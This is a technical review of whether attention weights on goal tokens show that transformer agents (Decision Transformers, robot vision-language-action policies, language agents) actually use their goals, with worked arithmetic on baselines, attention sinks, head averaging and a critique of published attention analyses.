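# Attention to goal tokens as evidence that a transformer agent uses its goal

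## What does it mean for an agent to use its goal inputs?

Goal-conditioned agents are programs that choose actions towards a goal supplied while they run, so one trained network can serve many goals. The goal may be a score to reach, a deadline, a place to arrive at, or a sentence such as "put the bowl on the stove". Many of these agents are transformers, neural networks that process their input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents one small piece of the input, such as a word, a patch of a camera image, or the position of a robot's joints. The tokens that represent the goal are the goal tokens, which some authors call conditioning tokens or command tokens.

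As it runs, a transformer computes attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from each of the others. Researchers can easily read these weights, and they often average the weights on the goal tokens to judge whether an agent relies on its goal. Whether that judgement is sound depends on what "relies on" means and on how information about the goal gets from the input to the action.

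### Agents that receive their goal as input

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent typically learns to predict how much reward an action will bring and then prefers actions with high predictions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead. The agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and the network maps the command and the current situation to an action. A command can also name a state in which the agent should finish. Supervised learning, which fits a network to known pairs of inputs and outputs, is enough to train such an agent, because any stretch of past behaviour is a correct example of how to get the result it produced. If an agent happened to collect three points in five steps, its first action was a correct response to the command "three points in five steps".

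*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. It uses a behaviour function $B(a, s, d^r, d^h)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the command specifies a total reward (a return) of $d^r$ over a horizon of $d^h$ steps. The paper's toy example has four states. In the starting state, action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only move loses 1 point; action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode. The correct action is therefore $a_1$ for "2 points in one step", $a_2$ for "1 point in one step", and $a_1$ for "1 point in two steps", since 2 − 1 = 1. The state is the same in all three cases, and changing only the horizon in the "1 point" command changes the correct action from $a_2$ to $a_1$. After every step, the program updates the command by subtracting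 the reward just received from $d^r$ and one step from $d^h$.

The Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applies a closely related idea to whole histories. It is a transformer that learns to predict actions from sequences of the form

$$\dots,\ \hat R_t,\ s_t,\ a_t,\ \hat R_{t+1},\ s_{t+1},\ a_{t+1},\ \dots$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$ the return-to-go, the reward still to come from step $t$ up to the last step $T$. In recorded data the return-to-go is a fact about what happened next. When the agent runs, the future is unknown, so the user fills in $\hat R_1$ with the return that they want, and the program then applies

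$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t.$$

If the target is 100 and the first reward is 5, the second return token holds 95. The network receives three tokens for each of the last $K$ steps. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 30 for most of their Atari games, so a full window holds 30 goal tokens, each with its own value. They say their method differs in practice from upside-down reinforcement learning mainly in its architecture and longer context. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both approaches together with supervised learning on goal states.

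Vision-language-action models are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) added an image encoder to a language model with about seven billion parameters and trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Each movement in OpenVLA consists of seven numbers. The range of each number is divided into 256 bins, and each bin has its own token in the language model's vocabulary, so the network predicts movements the way it predicts the next words of a text. Newer policies mostly generate continuous movements, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts. The model in *π0* (2024), for instance, takes in images, the instruction and the robot's own state, followed by 50 action tokens that start as random noise, which it refines into the next 50 movements. In all these policies, the goal tokens are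 the words of the instruction, and unlike a return-to-go, they normally stay the same throughout an episode.

Language models that act in text environments, such as simulated households or web shops, have a similar setup. Their goal tokens are the task description in the prompt, and their actions are generated text.

### How a goal token can reach the action

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula that these agents share. Each token $i$ carries a vector. From this vector an attention head, the basic unit of the mechanism, computes three others with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens that it may read, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

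$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. The left-hand expression is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes each reading token's weights sum to one. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In one head, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value vector in the average that token $i$ takes in.

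A causal mask prevents each token from receiving information from later tokens. It sets the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their attention weights are exactly zero.

Each layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a network stacks many layers. (The original transformer had six layers of eight heads in its encoder and the same number in its decoder.) A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector, an arrangement called a residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total a "residual stream", the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Two of the paper's observations bear on goal tokens: heads move information from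 one token's stream to another's, and where a head reads is separate from what it carries over. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ describe where the head reads, while the matrices that produce and process the values determine what it carries over.

Designs differ in which token position the network uses to predict the action. A Decision Transformer predicts $a_t$ from the final vector at the state token $s_t$. (The published pseudocode calls these vectors "actions", so it is easy to mistake them for the vectors at the action tokens. Those would be unsuitable for training because each action token already contains the action to be predicted.) With a full window of 30 steps, the last state token can attend to 89 tokens, including itself, and 30 of them are return tokens.

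OpenVLA generates the seven numbers of an action one after the other, each from the token just before it, so no single token predicts the whole action. In π0's successor, described in *π0.5* (2025), a final linear layer turns the 50 action tokens into movements. According to *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), these tokens can attend to all the image and instruction tokens and to one another, but the image and instruction tokens cannot attend to them. GR00T N1.7, another robot policy, keeps the action generator more separate. Its action tokens attend to the vision-language model's output in special cross-attention layers, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that, by default, a mask lets them attend to the language tokens only in every fourth such layer. "The attention from the action to the goal" is therefore one row of weights per head in a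 Decision Transformer, fifty rows per head in π0.5, and absent from much of GR00T N1.7.

### Goal use as a difference between actions

An agent uses its goal to the degree that its actions change when the goal changes and everything else stays fixed. Write $h$ for everything else: past observations and actions, the current camera image, the robot's position. Write $\pi(\cdot \mid h, g)$ for the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions under goal $g$. Then goal use, for one history and one pair of goals, is

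$$U(h; g, g') = D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h, g),\ \pi(\cdot \mid h, g')\big),$$

where $D$ is some distance between probability distributions. For a short list of possible actions a convenient choice is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the goal makes no difference and 1 if the agent never takes the same action under both goals. For continuous movements researchers often compare the predicted movements themselves. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, use the mean squared difference between predictions under the original and the altered instruction, with the same image in both cases, and apply it layer by layer inside the network.

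Policies that start from random noise give different movements on different runs even when the goal is the same, so a fair comparison between goals either keeps the random seed fixed or compares many runs under each goal. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) includes the seed when it writes the policy as $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell; \xi)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, $\ell$ is the instruction and $\xi$ is the seed.

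Changing the goal of a Decision Transformer requires changing every return token in the window. If the target drops from 100 to 60, each return token should drop by 40. Lowering only the latest one would imply that the agent had earned 40 points of reward it never received, and the resulting sequence would be unlike anything in the network's training data.

The choice of the two goals also matters. If a robot has to cross the room for either of two errands, it should begin the same way for both, so $U = 0$ is correct. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using replacement tasks for which the originally recorded action is unsuitable, so that repeating it counts as a failure to respond. A policy could also respond to one part of a goal and ignore another. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* separates the part of an instruction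 that names the object and the task from the part that specifies the manner, such as the path to take or the place to grip.

With this definition it is possible to pull apart four claims that often run together in talk about agents that "follow" their goals.

The goal is *available* if the goal tokens are in the input and the mask leaves some path from them to the action. One can check this from the code. The goal is *encoded* if an observer could recover it from the network's activations, the vectors that the network computes between input and output. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the goal from the activations. The agent *uses* the goal in choosing its action if $U$ is above zero in situations where the two goals require different actions. The goal is *achieved* if the episode ends as the goal specifies.

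If an agent uses its goal, the goal must be available to it and leave some trace in its activations, since the network computes its actions from them, although a simple probe may fail to find the trace. But availability and a trace do not imply use. Liu and colleagues give an example from a language model that they had trained to restate its task before acting. The task in the prompt was to put two phones in a safe. The model wrote this down correctly but then moved the phone it was holding into a drawer, as in the original recording.

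Unlike the others, achievement depends on the world as well as on the agent. A robot can reach for the right cup because of its instruction and then drop the cup. A Decision Transformer may well act differently when the user demands a thousand points in a game that offers only a hundred, but it will still fall short. An agent can also achieve its goal without using it.

### One cup and two cups

Suppose a robot faces a table with a single cup on it and receives the instruction "pick up the cup". A policy that uses the instruction will pick up the cup, but so will a policy that ignores it and always grasps whatever object it sees. Both succeed every time, so more trials of this kind cannot distinguish them.

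Now put a red cup and a blue cup on the table, and let users ask for each equally often. The reading policy still succeeds every time. A policy that ignores the instruction grasps the red cup with some probability $p$ whatever the user wants, so its success rate is

$$\tfrac12\, p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12.$$

No choice of $p$ helps. In total variation, $U$ between "red" and "blue" is 1 for the reading policy and 0 for the other.

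Even with a second cup, success is not a good test of whether the policy uses its instructions. If users ask for the red cup nine times out of ten, a policy that always takes the red cup succeeds in 90 percent of trials even though $U = 0$. To see that it ignores its instructions, one has to look separately at the trials where users ask for the other cup, or swap the instruction and check whether the arm moves differently.

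The amount of room that a data set leaves for such shortcuts has a simple bound. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, consider the conditional mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$, which measures how much the instruction $\ell$ says about the action $a$ for someone who already knows the visual scene $v$. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known:

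$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

With one cup and one possible request, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is zero. With two equally likely requests it is one bit, and with the nine-to-one mixture about 0.47 bits. Lian and colleagues argue that it is often near zero in robot data, because operators tend to record one task repeatedly in one fixed scene. *APT* (2026) shows that if $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most $\epsilon$, the best policy given only the images has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best policy also given the instruction.

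Lian and colleagues go further and say that a vanishing bound prevents the network from learning any dependence on the instruction. This seems too strong, because the bound concerns only the demonstrations. When it is zero, a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it can fit the demonstrations equally well, so the data do not determine which one training produces. Expecting the policy that ignores the instruction requires a further premise, stated in *APT*, that this policy is simpler and training favours simpler solutions. That premise may not hold for a network that has already learned a good deal about language.

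Return commands have the same weakness. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes for training, and they warn that the trained agent may not reliably follow commands for low returns. If nearly all the training episodes end with a similar score, the desired return hardly helps the agent predict the action.

When OpenVLA's developers were choosing a language model to build on, two candidates, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, did about equally well in scenes with a single object. But in five tasks with several objects, where the robot had to move the one that the instruction named, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. The robot benchmark LIBERO-Goal is an extreme version of the two-cup table because, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, one scene supports ten goals. A policy without instructions should get about one in ten right there. One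 that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone scored 9.8 percent, though it had done well on tasks where the scene revealed the goal.

### Goals, habits and the appeal of attention

An agent that continues a habit looks the same as one that pursues its goal as long as both lead to the same action. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has picked up a book, walked to a shelf and stopped in front of it. Putting the book on the shelf is the obvious next move, but it is wrong if the task was to put the book on the desk, and nothing in the sequence so far shows that. A network can learn to predict the recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing the familiar sequence, and training rewards both equally.

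Whether an agent uses its goal inputs becomes visible, and matters most, when someone changes the goal in a familiar setting. A user who asks a household robot for the other bottle, or tells a shopping agent not to buy after all, needs the agent to follow the new instruction even when everything else in the scene favors the old action. Good results on the usual tasks don't show that it will. Anyone who wants to rely on such an agent needs evidence about whether it uses its goal, preferably before a new goal conflicts with its habits.

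Attention weights are an appealing place to look for this evidence because every run of the network produces them, so no second experiment is needed. They sum to one, so they look like shares that the network divides among its inputs. The name "attention" encourages this reading. Vaswani and colleagues also suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples of heads whose patterns seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

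There is also a solid architectural reason. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between tokens; the feed-forward parts handle each token alone. In a Decision Transformer the target return sits in its own tokens and the action comes out at the state token, so whatever effect the target has must pass through attention weights somewhere. If all the later tokens gave the return tokens a weight of zero, in every head and every layer, goal use would be zero as well. (A softmax never produces an exact zero for a token that the mask leaves visible, so in practice the argument needs a word like "negligible", and then it also needs to know how large the value vectors are.)

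A model may still use the task description while attending less to it, because later tokens can also carry information about the task. Liu and colleagues make this point, and for that reason they also replaced the task and counted how often the model still produced the old action. Their introduction is less careful and treats a drop in attention as a drop in use. After finding that seven language models attended less to the task description as training went on, they write that this "directly shows that training reduces reliance on task descriptions".

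## How are many attention weights turned into one score for the goal?

To tell whether a model attends less to its task than it used to, researchers need a single score for its attention to the task, but a transformer produces many attention weights. In the runs of π0.5 that *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* examines, 50 action tokens pass through 18 layers at each of ten denoising steps. With only one head per layer, that would make 9,000 rows of attention weights for one chunk of movements, and an episode contains many chunks. To get one score, researchers select some of these rows, add up the weights on the goal tokens in each, and average the sums. The same weights can give a high or low score depending on how researchers do this.

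### Sum within a row, then average

Let $\alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ be the weight with which token $i$ reads token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and let $G$ be the set of goal tokens. The goal share of one row is the sum

$$s_i^{(l,h)} = \sum_{j \in G} \alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}.$$

It lies between zero and one. The remaining steps are averages. If $Q$ is the set of reading tokens (the query tokens), $H$ the number of heads per layer, $L$ the number of layers and $M$ the number of recorded moments from all episodes, the overall goal share is

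$$S = \frac{1}{M\,L\,H\,|Q|} \sum_{m} \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \sum_{i \in Q} s_{i}^{(l,h)}(m).$$

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for simulated household tasks using instructions that varied in detail. Their paper, *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, describes the measurement completely. They drop the markers at the beginning and end of the sequence, sum each action token's attention weights over the text, and average these sums over action tokens, heads and samples. They then rescale the results so that the shares of all input regions add up to one. They compare each of the 32 layers separately instead of averaging over them.

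Which tokens belong in $Q$ depends on the question. If the question is what the action takes directly from the goal, $Q$ should contain the tokens from which the network predicts the action. These are the latest state token in a Decision Transformer and the 50 action tokens in π0.5. An average over every token in the sequence would mostly reflect other tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens followed by seven action tokens, less than one percent of the rows belong to the action.

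*SpecPrune-VLA* (2025), a method for speeding up robot policies by discarding unneeded image tokens, measures attention from the image tokens instead. It scores each image token by averaging its attention weights over all instruction tokens and all heads in layers 15 and 32, then keeps the tokens with the highest scores. A high score means that the image patch draws on the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the action draws on the patch or the instruction.

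### Correcting for the number of tokens

A larger group of tokens tends to get a larger share of attention simply because it has more tokens. In one of Huang and colleagues' agents, the text got a smaller share with coarse instructions than with medium ones in 23 of 32 layers. They take this as supporting evidence that coarse instructions push an agent towards relying on vision. But their coarse instructions averaged about 34 words and their medium ones about 39, so attention spread evenly across all tokens would also have given the text a smaller share.

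There are two common corrections. Per-token density divides the goal share by the number of goal tokens. Enrichment divides it by the goal's share of the tokens:

$$D = \frac{S}{|G|}, \qquad E = \frac{S}{|G|/N} = N \cdot D,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens that the reader can attend to. If the reader gave every token the same weight, $E$ would be 1.

An invented policy has 768 image tokens, 200 language tokens and 50 action tokens, 1,018 in all. Its action tokens place 50 percent of their attention on the image, 30 percent on the language and 20 percent on one another. The last column of the table rescales the densities to add up to 100 percent.

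| Group | Share of attention | Share of tokens | Enrichment | Rescaled density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 50% | 75.4% | 0.66 | 10.6% |
| Language | 30% | 19.6% | 1.53 | 24.4% |
| Action | 20% | 4.9% | 4.07 | 65.0% |

The image ranks first by total attention but last by both corrected scores. A reader who sees "65 percent" without a formula can't tell that the action tokens got only a fifth of the attention.

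Published work uses all of these versions, sometimes under misleading names. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, measured how much vision-language models attend to an image while they reason. They call their score "attention mass", but it is a density, because they divide by the number of image tokens as well as by the numbers of heads and reasoning tokens.

*WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports rescaled densities. In one variant of its robot policy, special tokens trained to represent the coming movement scored 64.52 percent, the robot's state 28.10 percent, the instruction 7.26 percent and the image 0.12 percent. On average, an instruction token therefore got about 60 times the weight of an image token. The totals could be much closer. If there were 20 instruction tokens and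 500 image tokens, the instruction would get only about 2.4 times as much weight in total as the image.

*DIDO* (2026), a robot policy that predicts video as well as movements, is the clearest example of enrichment. Its score is a value-based attribution rather than raw attention, but the arithmetic is the same. The 29 tokens that represent the gripper, the target object and their interaction make up 5.74 percent of the tokens that the action can read and receive 33.9 percent of the total attribution, an enrichment of 5.9. Within that set, the 17 tokens that carry the object's appearance have the largest share (18.7 percent) but the lowest enrichment (5.60), while the four gripper tokens have a share of 5.8 percent and the highest enrichment (7.32).

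The share measures the goal's contribution to the mixture that the action token takes in, while enrichment shows whether individual goal tokens stand out, so neither can replace the other. In the invented policy, a one-token goal could have an enrichment of 20 and still supply only 2 percent of the mixture.

### What even attention would look like

The uniform baseline is easy to compute if every reader sees the same tokens. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* reports that the first and last of π0.5's 50 action tokens together get 5.4 percent of the attention that falls on action tokens. Uniform attention would give them 2/50, or 4.0 percent, so their enrichment is 5.4/4.0, or 1.35.

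A causal mask makes the baseline depend on position. In a Decision Transformer, the first state token can attend only to one return token and itself, so even attention would put 50 percent on returns. The thirtieth can attend to 89 tokens, 30 of them returns, so the baseline falls to 34 percent. Averaging over all the state tokens in a 30-timestep window therefore mixes thirty different baselines.

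Language agents have a related problem because their history grows while the task description stays the same length. If the description takes up 100 tokens, attention spread evenly over the context gives it 20 percent when the context holds 500 tokens and 5 percent when it holds 2,000. A decline in the goal's share of attention during an episode therefore does not show that the agent is relying less on the task description.

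Jiang and colleagues used attention to measure how much each type of input contributes to π0.5's actions, and the instruction's share differed widely between settings. It was 25.6 to 27.9 percent on the robot benchmark LIBERO, 9.7 percent on a real robot, and only about 1.7 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. These shares are totals for each type of input, so we would need to know how many tokens each input supplied in each setting to tell how much of the gap reflects a change in what the policy reads.

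A network also doesn't spread its attention evenly when content plays no role. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* traces the excess attention on π0.5's outer action tokens to rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position in the sequence. In the first layer, removing the rotation without changing the content brought the two tokens' share back to 4.0 percent. Goal tokens often have a fixed position too, such as the start of a prompt, and this may explain part of their enrichment. A better baseline than $1/N$ would be the attention that neutral text of the same length gets in the same position.

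### When one token carries the group

Suppose that of the 30 points of attention on language in the invented policy, 25 fall on the first language token. With that token included, language has an enrichment of about 1.5. If one removes the token and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one again, the figure drops to about 0.34:

$$\frac{0.30}{200/1018} \approx 1.53, \qquad \frac{0.05/0.75}{199/1017} \approx 0.34.$$

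According to the first figure, the policy attends to its instruction more than the token count would suggest, but according to the second, it attends only a third as much. The policy is the same in both cases, and one token accounts for the whole difference. If that token is a formatting marker rather than a word of the instruction, only the second figure measures attention to the goal.

Many transformers place much of their attention on a beginning-of-sequence marker. This marker is the standard example of an attention sink, a token that draws much attention largely regardless of its content. Under an ordinary causal mask, the marker can attend only to itself, so later tokens get no information about the input from it, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*. Counting the marker as part of the goal would therefore be a mistake.

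Markers that come after the instruction are harder to classify. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) measured attention from the action-generating part of a robot policy over 128 simulated runs. Its ranking of instruction words by attention left out the markers that chat formats put around a prompt. Yet the marker for the assistant's role received more attention than any other text token, at 0.096, more than twice the figure for the top-ranked instruction word. The paper suggests that this marker may be a sink or an effect of the boundary. However, in the usual chat format the marker follows the user's text and, under a causal mask, can attend to all of it. The marker may therefore hold a summary of the instruction, in which case leaving it out hides some attention to the goal. It is safest to report the score both with and without the marker.

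Excluding tokens also makes the order of operations matter. When every row sums to one, averaging before or after computing shares gives the same result, but after an exclusion the rows have different sums. Suppose head A places 90 percent of its attention on the beginning marker, 8 percent on the goal and 2 percent elsewhere, and head B places none on the marker, 10 percent on the goal and 90 percent elsewhere. Excluding the marker and rescaling each head separately gives the goal 80 percent in A and 10 percent in B, an average of 45 percent. Adding the two heads before rescaling gives the goal 18 parts out of 110, or about 16 percent.

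In the first method, a head that attends almost entirely to the marker counts as much as any other head. Huang and colleagues average over heads before rescaling, and Jiang and colleagues combine all layers and heads before normalising. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* rescales each head separately for its figure on the outer action tokens but uses the full set of weights for the beginning marker, so its two kinds of percentage are not comparable.

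### When one head carries the signal

If one head in a four-head layer places 80 percent of its attention on the goal and the other three place none there, the average is 20 percent, the same as if all four placed 20 percent on it. In the invented policy, where language makes up 19.6 percent of the tokens, that average is an enrichment of 1.02, so the network appears to give its instruction no special attention. Yet the one head that attends to the instruction has an enrichment of about 4.1. Averaging dilutes such a head even more in a larger network, where one among 144 raises the average goal share by about half a percentage point.

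Robot policies do have heads that differ this much. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter to stop a robot arm from hitting things on the way to its target. The filter treats every object except the target as an obstacle, so they had to identify which object the policy was heading for at each moment, and they looked for that information in π0.5's attention. They recorded all the heads during four episodes and measured how much attention from the action tokens fell on the image of the object to pick up while the arm was reaching, and of the destination while it was placing. Only a small subset of heads carried a strong signal. They used the best one, head 3 in layer 12, in all their main experiments.

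Averaging over all heads would have weakened this signal considerably. The usual goal share would have missed it entirely, because the head attends to the target in the image, not to the words that name it. Fast attention code never stores the full table of weights, so Park and colleagues recomputed this head's weights with a softmax over the image tokens alone. These weights always sum to one over the image, even if the head places most of its attention elsewhere. The score can therefore be used to locate the target, but not to measure how much of the head's attention goes to the image.

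Among a hundred or more heads, some will score well on a handful of episodes by luck, so the best-scoring head needs to be tested on episodes that weren't used to choose it. Park and colleagues chose their head on short spatial tasks and later tested it on 80 episodes of longer tasks, 44 successful and 36 not. Early in an episode, attention on the target separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 89 percent of the time. Attention on the destination, which was irrelevant at that stage, did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55.

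Heads can also move in opposite directions. *Action QFormer* (2026) compares attention from the instruction to the image in a robot policy with and without updates from action training. In the ordinary policy, some heads stayed on or near the target object while others shifted to irrelevant parts of the image. Averaging the two kinds of heads could show little change even though both had changed a lot.

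### Layers, moments and episodes

Averaging attention over all layers can hide systematic changes from one layer to the next. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy whose action tokens can attend to features from a vision-language model, features from a video model that predicts future frames, and one another. In the first ten of its 30 layers, the vision-language features (which cover both the instruction and the current image) get 75.4 percent of the attention, the video features 14.1 percent and the action tokens 10.6 percent. In the middle layers attention shifts to the video features, and in the last layers the action tokens attend mainly to one another. Depending on the layers chosen, a researcher could say that this policy attends mostly to its instruction and the current image, or that it hardly attends to them.

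Reporting only the first layer is therefore risky, though it is convenient because tokens there still hold little besides their own content. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* measured attention at the first layer of the action generator, and one analysis of return tokens in a Decision Transformer also used only the first layer. Li and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their models attended more to the image while reasoning, but only in the middle and late layers. The early layers remained largely unchanged, so a study of those layers alone would have missed the effect.

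Sometimes the layers agree. Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, built a transformer that generates training data for robots. It represents the robot, the object, the obstacle and the goal by one token each, so group size cannot distort the comparison. In a one-layer version, averaged over heads, samples and 14 tasks, the robot token got the most attention and the goal token came second. They found the same order in an eight-layer version, which they checked over five rounds of training. The model also receives the task's identity through its normalisation layers rather than through a token, so attention scores cannot measure the use of that information.

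The result also depends on which part of the episode the average covers. Park and colleagues' head had an AUC of 0.89 over the period before the robot picked up the first object or the first third of the episode, whichever ended first. Over whole episodes, its AUC was 0.70.

Pooling all timesteps also gives long episodes more weight, and failures are often long because the agent keeps trying until time runs out. Suppose a success lasts 100 steps with a goal share of 30 percent and a failure lasts 500 steps with a share of 10 percent. The average goal share is 20 percent if each episode counts equally, but about 13 percent if each step does. *EWAM* avoids this kind of imbalance by averaging within each of 50 tasks before averaging across them.

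### What a report should disclose

A paper that scores attention to the goal should describe the score in enough detail for someone else to recompute it. It should specify the reading tokens and the goal tokens, how boundary markers were handled, which tokens the denominator includes, and whether rescaling came before or after averaging. It should report the baseline next to the score. Any overall mean should come with results for individual layers and heads, or at least for the highest-scoring head, because the mean can hide a single head that attends strongly to the goal.

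The spread needs the same care, because different measures of it cover different sources of variation. *EWAM* and *DIDO* both give 95 percent intervals from a bootstrap over tasks, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the tasks. These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. *EWAM* measured a single trained network, so its interval cannot show whether another training run would produce the same pattern. Huang and colleagues instead count layers. In one agent, the text's share was higher for medium instructions than for fine ones in 25 of 32 layers, and they report a p-value of 0.001. Their test treats the layers as independent, but each layer works on the output of the one before, so 32 layers of one network are much weaker evidence than 32 separately trained networks would be.

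If two networks start training from different random weights, head 3 in layer 12 of one has no particular counterpart in the other. It makes more sense to compare the highest goal share in each network, or the whole distribution of goal shares across heads, than to compare heads with the same number.

For a Decision Transformer, an adequate description could be short: "For each head in each layer, we summed the attention weights from the last state token to the 30 return tokens, out of 89 readable tokens. Uniform attention would give 34 percent. We averaged the sums within each episode and then over 100 episodes, and we report the range over five training seeds."

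## What has been concluded from attention to return tokens?

The first published attention plot from a Decision Transformer was about memory rather than goals. Chen and colleagues made it for Key-to-Door, a small grid game in which the player passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. Reaching the door earns one point, but only if the player picked up the key. An agent therefore has to connect the end of the episode with something that happened many steps earlier.

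For this plot, Chen and colleagues changed the model so that it predicted returns as well as actions, and they stopped supplying the first return token. They then overlaid the attention weights from all timesteps of one successful episode. The weights peaked near the points where the agent picked up the key and reached the door. Chen and colleagues inferred that the model had learned which states lead to reward, and that this made its return predictions accurate.

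The plot groups attention by time step, not by token type, so it doesn't show how much went to returns. This version of the model also predicts the return instead of receiving it as a request from the user. Another result in the same paper is better evidence about goal use. After training on 10,000 episodes of random play, an ordinary Decision Transformer succeeded in about 95 percent of trials when asked for the point, while an imitator trained on the same episodes without returns succeeded in less than 2 percent.

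### Little attention on the ant's return tokens

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, used an attention plot to explain why the return a Decision Transformer achieved was often far from the target. They wanted a single agent that can perform at any level a user asks for, such as a game opponent that suits both beginners and experts. In principle, a user could make a Decision Transformer play at a lower level just by lowering the target return.

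The main example is the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward mostly by running forward. The training data, called medium-replay, were recorded while another agent was learning to run, so the returns vary widely. If the agent hits its target exactly, its return-to-go reaches zero at the last step. With the trained Decision Transformer, the return-to-go fell in an almost straight line to far below zero, whatever the target. The ant kept collecting reward at about the same pace after earning the requested amount.

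Tanaka and colleagues suspected that the softmax in the attention layers made the agent insensitive to its target return. The more attention goes to states and actions, the less goes to returns, so the features from which the network predicts its action may contain little information about the target. To check this, they averaged the first-layer attention weights from the current state token over episodes. Most of the attention went to states and little to returns. They concluded that the target "would not significantly influence the predicted action", and in the abstract they attribute the agent's insensitivity to the scarce attention.

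*Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first-layer method to study a different question. Kim and colleagues plotted the first-layer attention weights of a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot. The attention spread over the whole window of 20 steps, with regular dips at the return tokens. They set the dips aside and asked why the network attended to distant steps at all, since in this task the current state is supposed to contain everything relevant about the past. When they replaced the queries and keys with a learned, fixed table of attention weights, the weights concentrated on recent tokens and performance improved. They concluded that the wide spread was an artifact of how attention computes its weights. They also cite Lawson and Qureshi (2023), who replaced the attention parameters learned for one simulated robot with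 those learned for another and saw almost no loss in performance. If so much of the attention pattern is incidental, the dips at the return tokens may be incidental too.

If attention were spread evenly over a 20-step window, the returns would receive 34 percent of it. Tanaka and colleagues describe the attention to returns as small but give no total to compare with this baseline. Decision Transformers for these robots normally have three layers with one head each, so averaging over heads can't have hidden a head that attends strongly to returns. However, the plot shows only one of the three layers.

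### What a target-return sweep measures

Besides the plot, Tanaka and colleagues offered evidence from a target-return sweep, in which they asked each trained agent for several returns and compared those with the returns it achieved. They used twelve data sets, three for each of four simulated robots. For each data set they chose seven evenly spaced targets, from the bottom 5 percent of recorded returns to the top 5 percent, and rescaled this range to run from 0 to 100. The agent from each of three training runs then played 100 episodes per target.

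Each cell in the table gives the average absolute gap between target and result, first for the Decision Transformer and then for the new model, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT).

| Training data | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-replay | 23.2 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 1.8 | 12.2 / 4.4 | 8.1 / 4.0 |
| medium-expert | 22.0 / 9.2 | 17.0 / 10.6 | 12.9 / 4.8 | 17.2 / 11.0 |
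| medium | 37.3 / 26.3 | 36.9 / 36.3 | 16.3 / 6.5 | 23.6 / 10.8 |

These errors are easier to interpret next to those of an agent that ignores its target. Such an agent does best if it always scores 50, in the middle of the range. Its average error over the seven targets is then

$$\frac{50 + 33.3 + 16.7 + 0 + 16.7 + 33.3 + 50}{7} \approx 28.6.$$

On the ant's medium-replay data, an agent whose returns are independent of the target would have an error of at least 28.6. The Decision Transformer's error was 23.2, much closer to 28.6 than to zero, which supports the claim that the target had little effect. But the error is below 28.6, so the target must have had some effect. An appendix to the paper lists this agent among those with a constant return regardless of the target, but a constant return could not have produced an error of 23.2.

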